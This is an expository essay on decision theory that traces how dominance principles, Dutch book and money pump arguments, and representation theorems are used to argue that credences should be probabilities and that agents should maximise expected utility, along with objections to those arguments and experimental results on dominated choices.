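# From Avoiding Dominated Options to Probability and Expected Utility

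## What dominance is, and what decision theory claims beyond it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, or anything else that can deliberate and act) should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. Its standard doctrine, expected utility theory, says that an agent's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and that the agent should choose the option whose possible results are best on average, with each result weighted by its probability. Many authors have argued that anyone who departs from this doctrine will in some situation choose an option that is worse than another available one, however things turn out. Decision theorists call such an option dominated, and hardly anyone defends choosing one. It is harder to say how much of expected utility theory follows from the principle that agents should avoid dominated options.

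Attempts to derive probability and expected utility from simpler principles go back about a century. Daniel Bernoulli stated something close to the rule of maximising expected utility in the eighteenth century, but Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, credits Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926, with first deriving it from axioms. Bruno de Finetti argued from bets to probability in the 1930s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their theorem about lotteries in 1944, Abraham Wald worked on statistical decision rules in the same decade, and Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together in 1954. Steve Omohundro, in the late 2000s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in 2017, applied such arguments to artificial agents. Johan Gustafsson has been revising the arguments from sequences of trades since 2010.

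### States, options and outcomes

A decision problem in its standard form has states, options and outcomes. A state is a full description of whatever the agent is uncertain about, and exactly one state is true. An option is something the agent can choose, and it yields one outcome in each state. Bradley's example is a traveller with an appointment. Walking gets her there a little late whatever the traffic. The bus gets her there early if the traffic is light and very late if it is heavy. Here are his numbers for how good each outcome is, with one more option added, a pointless detour on foot:

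| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | −2 | 1 |
| Walk | −1 | −1 |
| Walk the long way round | −2 | −2 |

One option statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. It strictly dominates the other if it is better in every state. Walking is better than the detour in both states, so it strictly dominates the detour. The bus is better than the detour in light traffic and equally good in heavy traffic, so it dominates the detour, but not strictly. Let A(s) be the outcome of option A in state s, and let ≿ mean "at least as good as" and ≻ mean "better than". Then A dominates B when A(s) ≿ B(s) for every s and A(s) ≻ B(s) for at least one s, and A strictly dominates B when A(s) ≻ B(s) for every s.

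Weak dominance gives a reason to choose an option only if its advantage falls outside what Savage calls null events, which are sets of states that the agent is certain will not occur. If the traveller is certain that the traffic will be heavy, the bus is better than the detour only in a state she has ruled out, so she can take the detour without giving up anything she expected to get. Strict dominance does not need this condition. Both forms assume that the choice does not influence which state is true, and an argument from dominance can go badly wrong when it does.

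Otherwise, the principle requires only a ranking of the outcomes within each state, because every comparison stays within one column of the table. The traveller doesn't need to know how likely heavy traffic is, or whether the gain from arriving early is larger than the loss from arriving very late.

### How little the principle settles

Dominance settles few choices because it uses so little information. It rules out the detour, which nobody was considering, but doesn't determine whether to walk or take the bus.

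Dominance rules out some options but does not rank the rest. With two states, for example, three options might have the payoffs (2,2), (1,10) and (10,1). Compared with either of the others, each option is better in one state and worse in the other, so dominance rules out none of them. An agent who is almost certain that the second state is true can still choose (10,1) without choosing a dominated option, even though it would get 1 in that state when it could have had 10. A very cautious agent who looks only at the worst case can choose (2,2).

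Expected utility is far more demanding here. Let p be the probability of the first state, and treat the payoffs as utilities. The three options then have expected values of 2, 10 − 9p and 1 + 9p. The last two always add up to 11, so at least one of them is 5.5 or more, and (2,2) is never the best choice for any value of p. Yet no option on the list dominates it. (Tossing a fair coin to decide between the other two would give an average of 5.5 in either state, but to call that better than a sure 2 is already to assume that averages are the right thing to compare.)

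At least with finitely many states, an agent who maximises expected utility and gives every state some probability will refuse dominated options. If one option is at least as good as another in every state, and better in a state with positive probability, its expected utility must be higher. The converse, that an agent who refuses dominated options maximises expected utility, needs extra premises.

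### Three readings of the principle

Most of those premises come in through the word "option". The instruction not to accept a dominated alternative has at least three readings:

- **Single options.** Never choose an option when another option available at that moment dominates it.
- **Whole plans.** Never carry out a dominated plan, where a plan is a complete specification of what the agent will do at every choice it may face or after every observation it may make.
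- **Dispositions.** Never have preferences or habits of choice that would produce a dominated result in some possible situation, whether or not that situation ever arises.

An example from Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates the difference between dominance and what decision theory claims beyond it. A diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom. He pays one cent to switch to pineapple, then accepts free switches from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom. He ends up with the slice he would have had anyway and one cent less.

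The diner never chose a dominated option at any single step. When he paid, he was choosing between mushroom and pineapple minus a cent, and he preferred the second. At the last offer, the cent was gone whichever slice he took. He could have had mushroom and kept the cent only by following a plan of refusing every offer. That plan dominates what he did, so he breaks the principle only if it applies to whole plans.

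Now suppose nobody ever makes him these offers. He eats his mushroom pizza and goes home, and no plan he has carried out is dominated. We can then fault him only on the reading about dispositions. The same is true if he foresees all three offers and turns down the first, since he keeps his cent even though his tastes are still circular.

The well-known arguments all apply at these later levels. A money pump is a sequence of trades like the diner's, each acceptable to the agent, after which it has paid for something it could have kept for free. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents a money pump argument whose conclusion is that an agent with transitive preferences would not be "vulnerable to choosing a dominated option". Vulnerability concerns what would happen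 if the right trader came along, so this is the reading about dispositions.

Moving from single options to plans is already a substantive step. In criticising a different argument, that maximising expected utility pays off in the long run, Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, grants that choices which are good one by one plausibly make up a good sequence, but denies the converse, since a good sequence may contain choices that are bad in themselves. The money pump relies on the contrapositive of the claim he grants, that if a sequence is bad, some choice in it must be bad. That is plausible, but it does not follow from dominance among single options, and the diner can reject it by insisting that every swap was an improvement when he made it. An argument that the agent should make a particular choice *because* it belongs to the best plan needs the converse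 that Easwaran denies, which is much harder to defend. The essay *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* likewise separates the relation between choices made before and after receiving information from the question of how to score a gamble.

Extending the argument to dispositions requires another premise, that being prepared to do badly in a situation that may never arise is a defect now. One defence is to treat the hypothetical loss as a symptom. Easwaran mentions a proposal of this kind by Christensen, on which preferences merely illustrate an inconsistency in the agent's attitudes. This is reasonable, but its defenders must then show that the attitudes are inconsistent, and they can no longer rely on the money the agent might have lost to show it.

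### What the arguments are supposed to deliver

The first target is the claim that credences, meaning degrees of belief expressed as numbers, should be probabilities. Writing P(A) for the credence in a proposition A, the axioms are:

1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every A.
2. P(A) = 1 if A is true in every state.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

It follows that P(A) + P(not A) = 1, so if someone is 60% confident that a coin will land heads and 70% confident that it will not, their credences are not probabilities. Conditional probabilities obey the rule P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B). Statewise dominance is defined in terms of outcomes, without reference to degrees of belief. Any derivation of these axioms from dominance therefore needs a premise that ties credences to something that can go better or worse in a state, such as the payoff of a bet or the credence's distance from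 the truth.

The second target is the rule for choice. Where u is the agent's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, the expected utility of an option A is

EU(A) = P(s₁)·u(A(s₁)) + P(s₂)·u(A(s₂)) + … + P(sₙ)·u(A(sₙ)),

and the agent should choose an option for which this sum is highest. With even odds on heavy traffic, the bus comes to 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. Walking comes to −1, so the traveller should take the bus. She should switch to walking once the probability of heavy traffic passes two thirds.

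The formula makes sense only if the utilities carry more information than a ranking. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers record only the order of the four outcomes, we can replace the 5 with a 10 and keep the same order, and then the second gamble has the higher average, 5 against 3. This problem doesn't arise for dominance, which uses only the ranking.

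Ramsey's solution, which von Neumann and Morgenstern also adopted, was to measure strength of preference with lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that she likes exactly as much as Bangkok for certain determines Bangkok's position between them. If that lottery gives Cardiff a 3/4 chance, Bangkok is at 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. A scale from 1 to 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and serve just as well, because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

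This procedure assumes that she values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on preferences. Below, A, B and C are any lotteries (a sure outcome counts as one), and A ~ B means the agent is indifferent between A and B. The lottery pA + (1−p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
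| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | The agent can compare any two lotteries. |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | Preferences do not run in circles. |
| Independence | For 0 < p ≤ 1: A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C | A component that two lotteries share makes no difference to which is better. |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1−p)C ~ B for some p between 0 and 1 | Some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as what lies between them. |

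The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries built from them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so any other function that meets this condition has the form a·u + b, with a positive.

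The proof first uses continuity to find, for each outcome, an equally good mixture of the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in that mixture becomes the outcome's utility, as with Bangkok. Independence allows one to replace each prize in a lottery with its matching mixture without changing the lottery's value. Multiplying out the probabilities then gives a single lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and its chance of the best outcome is the expected utility of the original lottery. Independence also guarantees that a higher chance of the best outcome is better. With completeness and transitivity, it follows that the original lotteries are ranked by their expected utilities.

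### What a representation theorem proves

Results of this form are called representation theorems, because they show that a utility function can represent a pattern of preferences. The mathematics is undisputed. It proves that an agent obeys the four axioms if and only if the agent can be described as maximising expected utility. It gives no reason to obey the axioms, and none of them is the dominance principle.

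The axioms also differ in how well supported they are. Bradley finds compelling grounds for transitivity but thinks that completeness "cannot plausibly be said to be a requirement of rationality", since people often have no view on a comparison and sometimes should not have one yet. He suggests that theorists assume it partly because it makes the proofs easier. Many people violate independence in the cases Maurice Allais described in 1953, and they do not seem obviously irrational. Continuity seems wrong to some readers when death is a possible outcome, because they believe they would not accept any chance of dying to gain $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this well by pointing out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

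The theorem also does not show that anyone calculates expected utilities. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Decision Theory*, rational agents need only act as if they maximised expected utility. They may lack the concept. The theorem does not specify the agent's aims or provide a way to compare one person's utilities with another's. It takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given, so it cannot support the claim that credences should be probabilities. Savage's theorem was designed to support that claim as well.

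A deeper worry is whether credences and utilities come before an agent's preferences or merely summarise them. If they come first, the theory can prescribe preferences to match. Easwaran points out that if they merely summarise preferences, expected utility has nothing to prescribe, because an agent's utility function is then defined to fit their preferences, so the two cannot conflict. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, go further and argue that representation theorems can neither characterise credences and utilities nor justify the norms that philosophers base on them.

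That last criticism is strongest against someone who offers the theorem on its own. Writers who start from dominance use the theorem as one step in a longer argument. For each axiom, they try to show separately that an agent who violates it can end up with a dominated result. The normative case for the axioms depends on these demonstrations, which vary in rigour. Yudkowsky describes his own as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", and says the real proofs are elsewhere.

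## Arguments from bets: why beliefs should be probabilities

Ramsey and de Finetti used bets to connect credences to outcomes that can be compared for dominance. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. De Finetti identified an agent's credence in heads with the price at which the agent is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If that price is 60 cents, the credence is 0.6.

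The person in the earlier example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* has a credence of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails. A bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays $1 on heads for $0.60 and one that pays $1 on tails for $0.70, the prices she considers fair. She pays $1.30 in total and receives $1, because exactly one ticket wins.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket, bought for $0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
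| Tails ticket, bought for $0.70 | −0.70 | +0.30 |
| Both tickets | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Neither ticket | 0 | 0 |

Either ticket alone might have made her money, but buying neither strictly dominates buying both. If her credences had added up to less than 1, say 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for 90 cents and collected $1.

### A book for each axiom

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Susan Vineberg shows how to construct bets that guarantee an agent a loss for each way of violating the probability axioms. Q(A) is the agent's price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true.

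If Q(A) is negative, say −0.10, selling the ticket means paying someone 10 cents to take it. The agent loses 10 cents if A is false and $1.10 if A is true.

If A is true in every state and Q(A) is 0.90, the bookmaker buys the ticket for 90 cents and collects $1. If Q(A) is above 1, he sells her the ticket instead.

For additivity, suppose A and B cannot both be true, and Q(A or B) is less than Q(A) + Q(B). The agent buys the tickets on A and on B and sells the ticket on "A or B". If A or B is true, she collects $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on another. If neither is true, no ticket pays. The payouts cancel in every state, so she loses the difference in prices, Q(A) + Q(B) − Q(A or B). With prices of $0.20 for rolling a one, $0.20 for rolling a two and $0.30 for rolling either, she loses 10 cents however the die lands. If Q(A or B) is too high, the bookmaker reverses every trade and she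 again loses in every state.

These recipes together prove the Dutch book theorem: for any prices that violate the axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. De Finetti's own theorem is more general. As Seidenfeld (2007), in *Decision Theories for Some IPs*, states it, the agent names a price P(X) for each of several quantities X that depend on the state. (A ticket is the special case in which X is 1 or 0.) She must then accept any finite sum of gambles of the form

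β[X − P(X)],

where β is a small number, positive when she buys and negative when she sells. Her prices are incoherent if some such sum comes to less than −ε in every state, for some ε above zero. De Finetti proved that her prices are coherent if and only if they are the expected values of those quantities under some probability distribution. The distribution need only be finitely additive, meaning that the addition rule covers any finite number of exclusive propositions.

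The theorem does not require her to have a price for everything. In Seidenfeld's example, someone prices four propositions about a die as if the die were fair: that it lands on 1, on 3 or 6, on 1, 2 or 3, and on 1, 2 or 4. Her price for "4 or 6" must then be 1/3, but her price for "6" can be anything from 0 to 1/3. Her four prices determine the prices of only 22 of the 64 propositions about how the die lands.

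### Why the argument needs the converse

The threat of a sure loss gives people a reason to have credences that obey the probability axioms only if such credences protect them from it. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that if an agent's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* indicates that the proof needs only expected values. A bet at the agent's own price has an expected value of zero by her own probabilities. Expected values add, so any combination of these bets also has an expected value of zero. If a combination lost money in every state, its expected value would be negative, so no combination can guarantee a loss.

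The result is limited to finitely many bets because infinitely many cause problems even for agents who obey the axioms, as a later section explains. It also depends on which states are listed. Vineberg points out that if the second axiom covers only tautologies, someone can obey it and still lose for certain by betting against "nothing is both red and green all over", which is necessarily true but not a tautology.

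### Conditional bets and learning

A conditional bet on A given B is a bet on A that the bookmaker cancels and refunds if B is false. The agent's price for it is her conditional credence, P(A given B). A similar book supports the rule that P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B). *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* considers an agent whose prices are 0.60 for B, 0.70 for A given B and 0.20 for "A and B". The rule requires 0.42 for the last. The bookmaker can sell her the conditional bet for 70 cents, sell her a ticket that pays 70 cents if B is true (its fair price is 0.70 × 0.60, or 42 cents), and buy the ticket on "A and B" from her for 20 cents.

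| | B false | B true, A false | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet | 0 | −0.70 | +0.30 |
| 70-cent ticket on B | −0.42 | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Ticket on "A and B", sold | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Total | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

The loss is exactly the gap between 0.42 and 0.20.

All of these prices are set at a single moment, so they don't determine what the agent's credence in A should be once she has learned that B is true. The usual answer, conditionalization, is that her new credence in A should equal her old credence in A given B. Ian Hacking noticed in 1967 that the basic theorem doesn't establish this rule. As long as her new credences are probabilities, no set of bets at her new prices alone can guarantee her a loss. Seidenfeld notes the same limit in de Finetti's theory.

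David Lewis found a way across it with bets at two different times. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.8 in A given E, but plans to lower her credence in A to 0.6 if she learns E. Before she learns anything, the bookmaker sells her three tickets at her own prices:

- $1 if A and E are both true, for 40 cents.
- 80 cents if E is false, for 40 cents.
- 20 cents if E is true, for 10 cents.

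She has paid 90 cents. If E is false, she gets 80 cents back. If E is true, she gets 20 cents from the third ticket, and the bookmaker then buys a $1 ticket on A from her at her new price of 60 cents. That ticket cancels the first one, since both now pay $1 exactly when A is true. She has again received 80 cents, so she loses 10 cents in either case. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, showing that an agent who plans to conditionalize is safe from strategies like this one. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* extended both results to evidence with a prior probability of 0, where the ordinary formula would require dividing by zero.

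The argument applies only to someone who plans to violate the rule. The bookmaker has to price the third ticket before E comes in, so he must already know how she will respond. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that if she has no plan and simply ends up at 0.6, no strategy was bound to beat her. Dmitri Gallow adds that the argument also requires the things she might learn to exclude one another. If they overlap, learning any of them can raise her credence in their conjunction, and a bookmaker who foresees the rise can exploit someone who conditionalizes perfectly.

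The same method gives the wrong answer about Reflection, the principle that your current credence in a claim, on the supposition that you will later have credence r in it, should be r. An agent who violates Reflection faces a book much like Lewis's. In William Talbott's counterexample, a woman is 99% sure that she had spaghetti last night. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten and will have forgotten this dinner in a year, so she expects her credence that she ate it to be 0.1 by then. She shouldn't lower her credence now on the supposition that she will forget. A sure loss across time therefore can't be enough to establish irrationality. Conditionalization has additional support because an agent who plans to violate it has, at a single time, both a credence in A given E and a plan that treats a different number as the right one.

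### The argument as three premises

Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, discusses the basic argument, the one about credences at a single time, in a form with three premises:

1. **Ramsey's Thesis.** If an agent's credence in A is c, then for a ticket that pays S if A is true, rationality requires the agent to pay any price below c × S and to refuse any price above it. (A negative S covers selling.)
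2. **The Dutch book theorem.**
3. **The Domination Thesis.** Credences are irrational if they require the agent to make a series of choices that another available series dominates.

The second premise is mathematics, so any fault must be in the first or the third.

The third is dominance on the reading about dispositions, and it has attracted the simplest objections. Like the diner with circular tastes, the agent may never meet anyone who exploits her, or may anticipate the offers and refuse them. Alan Hájek also noticed that an agent with incoherent credences can be offered bets that guarantee her a gain, which he called a "Czech book". If someone buys the two coin tickets from our agent at her prices, she collects $1.30 and pays out $1, so she gains 30 cents for certain. If possible sure losses count against incoherence, why don't possible sure gains count equally in its favour?

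Hájek's solution is to let agents accept bets they consider favourable as well as those they consider exactly fair. Then coherent agents can have sure gains too, for instance when someone offers them both coin tickets for 45 cents each. Only incoherent agents can have sure losses, at least for finite sets of bets at one time. This restores the asymmetry, but the argument still depends entirely on the possible loss. In *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019), Pettigrew argues that nobody should judge credences by the losses they might lead to. He thinks the same objections defeat money pump arguments.

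Ramsey seems to have had a better idea. He wrote that if someone broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered", and he mentioned the cunning bettor only afterwards. A heads ticket and a tails ticket together guarantee a dollar. Our agent values that dollar at $1.30 when it is split into two tickets and at $1 when it is whole. This is a fault in her valuations whether or not anyone exploits it, and Brad Armendt calls it "divided-mind" inconsistency.

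This version is the most defensible and needs no bookmaker, but it does not cover every violation. Someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem violates the second axiom, because the theorem is true in every possible state. Yet she isn't necessarily valuing one thing in two ways. Vineberg describes a person who knows that a claim is either a logical truth or a contradiction but has no idea which. A credence of one half seems sensible given her evidence, but it exposes her to a sure loss. For hard mathematics, the axioms describe an ideal reasoner, and falling short of that ideal isn't obviously irrational. Some philosophers score credences by their accuracy instead, partly because they are dissatisfied with betting as a test of belief. The next section covers this approach.

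### From credences to prices

Ramsey's Thesis includes several assumptions about value. The most familiar is that value is linear in the stakes. But a person who pays 60 cents for a $1 ticket may sensibly refuse to pay $60,000 for a $100,000 ticket on the same coin. De Finetti kept the stakes small for this reason, though Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with small bets. Paying the bets in units of utility removes this problem but creates another, because the usual way of measuring utility uses lotteries whose probabilities are already given.

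Making a bet can also affect whether the proposition being bet on is true. Wolfgang Schwarz notes that an agent may be confident of A and still rightly refuse to pay much for a bet on A, because buying the bet would make A false.

The argument also requires the agent to buy or sell a bet at the same price. Darrell Rowbottom observes that a seller has the money now and pays later, which is often better than paying now and receiving money later. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* adds that if the other party chooses which side to take, that choice may reflect information the agent lacks.

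Brian Hedden's objection, from 2013, goes deeper. He holds that an agent should evaluate a bet by its expected utility even when her credences are incoherent, and that this rule conflicts with Ramsey's Thesis. Pettigrew illustrates the conflict with Cináed, who is 60% confident that it will rain and 20% confident that it won't. Someone offers him £65 for a ticket on which he must pay £100 if it rains. Ramsey's Thesis requires him to sell, since £65 is more than £60. But the expected utility of selling is

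0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8,

so by Hedden's rule he should refuse.

Under Hedden's rule, Cináed would be indifferent to buying a £100 rain ticket at £75, because 0.6 × 25 = 0.2 × 75, and a £100 no-rain ticket at £25. These prices add up to £100, so they are coherent although his credences are not, and the bookmaker gets nothing from this pair of tickets. Ramsey's Thesis sets the price of the rain ticket at £60, and Hedden's rule gives the same price only if Cináed's credence in "no rain" is 0.4. Assuming that the two rules agree here therefore means assuming that his credences add up to 1, which is part of what the argument was meant to prove.

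Pettigrew has two replies. The first is that an agent may follow either rule when the two disagree, and that credences are irrational if they even permit a dominated series of choices. The argument then works for anyone who finds Ramsey's Thesis at least reasonable, but Hedden can deny that it is reasonable.

His second reply accepts Hedden's rule and drops the book. Hedden had described an incoherent agent whom no bookmaker can exploit if she follows expected utility. There are three states, and her credences are 0.7 in the first, 0 in "second or third", 0.8 in "first or second", and 0 in the third. Pettigrew offers her these options:

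| | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 78 | 77 | 77 |
| Option B | 74 | 74 | 75 |

A is better than B in every state, yet A's expected utility is 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6, and B's is 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2. She will therefore choose B, a strictly dominated option, even though she is safe from Dutch books.

He proves that this generalises. Expected utility ranks every dominating option above the option it dominates if and only if the agent's credences are a probability function multiplied by a constant M, where 0 < M ≤ 1. If the credences lack this form, there are two ways of dividing the states into exclusive and exhaustive propositions where the credences add up to x on the first division and to a larger number y on the second. If option A has utilities just below y on the first division and option B has utilities just above x on the second, with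 all of A's utilities above all of B's, then A dominates B, but A's expected utility is below xy and B's is above it.

This leaves the value of M. Multiplying all credences by the same constant never changes which option has the higher expected utility, so the rule gives no reason to reject M = 0.5. In Pettigrew's example, Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it won't rain, but Dima has credence 0.01 that it will and Esther has 0.99. By expected utility, both should pay up to £100 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains. Pettigrew thinks Dima may surely refuse to pay £99, and he brings back Ramsey's Thesis for cases of this kind only, which looks like a small ad hoc fix.

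I think the second reply is a real improvement, because the agent goes wrong in a single choice between two options, with no series of bets to add up. With this reply, someone who already accepts expected utility can argue from dominance to probability, but the argument can't be used to derive expected utility from dominance.

### The package principle

The Dutch books against negative prices and against uncertainty about tautologies need only one bet each. The Dutch book against violations of additivity needs three, and it works only if an agent who accepts each bet separately must also accept all three together. This assumption is called the package principle, on which the value of several bets held together is the sum of their separate values.

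In Vineberg's counterexample, a man has $4 and needs $2 for the bus home. He likes two wagers equally, each risking $2 for a chance to win enough for a newspaper. He would take either one but not both, because he might lose both and have to walk. Schwarz applies the point to the Dutch book itself. An agent who cares about the net result of all her transactions has no evident reason to accept every bet in the book. Our coin bettor, already holding a heads ticket, can see that buying a tails ticket would turn a possible gain of 40 cents into a certain loss of 30, and can decline it.

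De Finetti put the principle into his definition by requiring the agent to accept every finite sum of acceptable gambles. Armendt defends it in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* as a constraint on rational preference, and thinks the argument has more value than most of its critics suppose. The principle is reasonable when the stakes are small and a dollar is worth the same to the agent whatever else she wins or loses, but dominance does not guarantee those conditions.

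### Experiments on dominated pairs of choices

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested in 1981 whether people evaluate choices separately. Participants saw two decisions on the same sheet:

- **First decision.** A: gain $240 for sure. B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000, and otherwise nothing.
- **Second decision.** C: lose $750 for sure. D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000, and otherwise nothing.

With large hypothetical stakes, 73% chose A and D, and with small real stakes 60% did. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case.

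B and C together stochastically dominate A and D, meaning they are at least as likely to yield any given amount or more, and more likely for some amounts. They do not dominate statewise, because the draws for B and D are independent. With probability 3/16, B's draw fails and D's draw results in no loss, so A and D yield a gain of $240 while B and C yield a loss of $750.

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. They divided the dollar amounts by 100 and used pounds. They told participants a day ahead that they would receive £22 for coming and might gain or lose from that amount, so that losses would feel more like losing their own money. In one version, participants saw the four combinations with the amounts already added up.

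| Version | Participants | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Small stakes, real money | 53 | 28% |
| Small stakes, hypothetical | 44 | 34% |
| Large stakes, hypothetical | 48 | 54% |
| Small stakes, real money, combinations shown | 45 | 0% |

In a survey of the American public with large hypothetical stakes, 66% of respondents chose the dominated pair, but only 6% did so when they saw the combinations. On another problem in the survey, roughly half chose the dominated pair, and 29% still did when they saw the combinations. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for that 29%. Assuming that everyone shares one utility function, they estimate that about 89% of people evaluate such decisions separately.

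The typical participant gives up $10 on average to avoid risk in the first decision, where B has an expected value of $250, and then accepts risk for no gain in the second. Swapping the two choices keeps the risk and recovers the $10. Anyone who evaluates choices separately, and would pay different amounts to avoid the same risk at different levels of wealth, can be led to choose a dominated combination in the same way. If the gambles can be correlated, anyone who evaluates choices separately and isn't neutral about risk can be too, which is de Finetti's theorem in another form.

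The experiments show that many people accept bets one at a time, so the bookmaker's method is realistic. The drop from 28% to 0% also suggests that participants accept dominance but had failed to notice that it applied. But how often people do something is no evidence that rationality requires it, and these results count against the package principle as a norm. If rationality required people to evaluate bets separately, they could avoid dominated combinations only by being risk-neutral about money. It is more plausible that participants should have added up the bets first.

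### Separate prices for buying and selling

Dropping the single price weakens the argument less than one might expect. The agent can instead name a highest price at which she will buy a ticket and a lowest price at which she will sell it, and do neither at prices in between. Someone who knows little about the weather in a distant town might buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains there for up to 25 cents, and sell it for 75 cents or more. Peter Walley built a general theory on such prices around 1990.

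A bookmaker can still exploit her if her buying prices for rain and for no rain add up to more than $1, or if her selling prices add up to less. In general, for finitely many bets, she avoids sure loss if and only if at least one probability function lies between her buying and selling prices for every bet. One half of the proof uses the expected-value argument again. No bet she accepts has a negative expected value under that function, so the sum of her bets can't be negative in every state. The other half uses a theorem from geometry about separating convex sets. When her buying and selling prices are equal for every bet, this is de Finetti's result.

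Avoiding sure loss requires an agent's prices to be compatible with at least one probability function, but it doesn't require her to have a specific one. For example, an agent who will buy a bet that pays $1 or nothing only at $0, and sell it only at $1, avoids sure loss, but we can't infer anything about her beliefs from those prices.

Many philosophers represent her state of mind with a set of probability functions, often called imprecise credences. She then needs a rule for choosing. Seidenfeld compares three rules, using options f, g and h. Option f is worth 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, g is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and h is worth 0.4 in both. The probability of the second state can be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

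| Rule | An option is acceptable if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | its lowest expected utility is the highest available | h |
| Maximality | no single alternative has higher expected utility on every probability in the set | f, g and h |
| E-admissibility | it has the highest expected utility on some probability in the set | f and g |

All three rules prevent sure loss and reduce to expected utility when the set contains only one probability. If we add a coin toss between f and g, worth 0.5 on average in either state, all three rules reject h. David Pearce proved in 1984 that, with finitely many states and options, any option that is not best under any probability is strictly dominated by such a mixture. His result assumes that a coin toss should be valued at its average.

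A problem arises when the agent chooses in stages. Suppose she sees how the coin lands and then chooses between h and whichever of f and g it selected. Under gamma-maximin she takes h either way, because h is worth 0.4 and the other option has a worst case of 0.25. If she could have committed herself before the toss, she would have chosen to follow the coin, which is worth 0.5.

### Elga's two bets

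Adam Elga argued in 2010 that problems of this kind show that credences should be precise. A bookmaker offers two bets on a proposition H, one straight after the other, and the agent knows that both are coming:

- **Bet A.** Lose $10 if H is true, win $15 if H is false.
- **Bet B.** Win $15 if H is true, lose $10 if H is false.

Taking both bets yields $5 for certain, so it strictly dominates refusing both. If p is the probability of H, and value is linear in money, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars and bet B is worth 25p − 10. These values add up to $5 whatever p is, so an agent with a precise credence will value at least one bet at $2.50 or more and accept it. For an agent whose probabilities run from 0.25 to 0.75, the value of each bet ranges from −$3.75 to $8.75. Under any of the three rules, she may refuse each bet when she considers it on its own, so she can end up refusing both and missing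 a certain $5.

The obvious reply is that she should choose among plans. On every probability in her set, refusing both bets is worth 0 and accepting both is worth 5, so none of the three rules allows the plan of refusing both. Elga responds by considering her position after she has refused bet A. Her prospects from bet B are then the same as those of someone who was never offered bet A, and that person may refuse bet B. A defender of plans has to say that the past offer makes a difference, and so must give up separability, the assumption that a later choice should depend only on what can still happen from that point.

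Another reply keeps separability and relies on the agent foreseeing her later choice. Under gamma-maximin, an agent who has taken bet A will also take bet B, because that turns a possible loss into a sure $5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B too and end with nothing. She foresees this, so she takes A. The two more permissive rules don't guarantee this result. If she expects to turn down B even after taking A, then refusing A is best on the probabilities above 0.6, so these rules allow her to refuse A and later refuse B as well.

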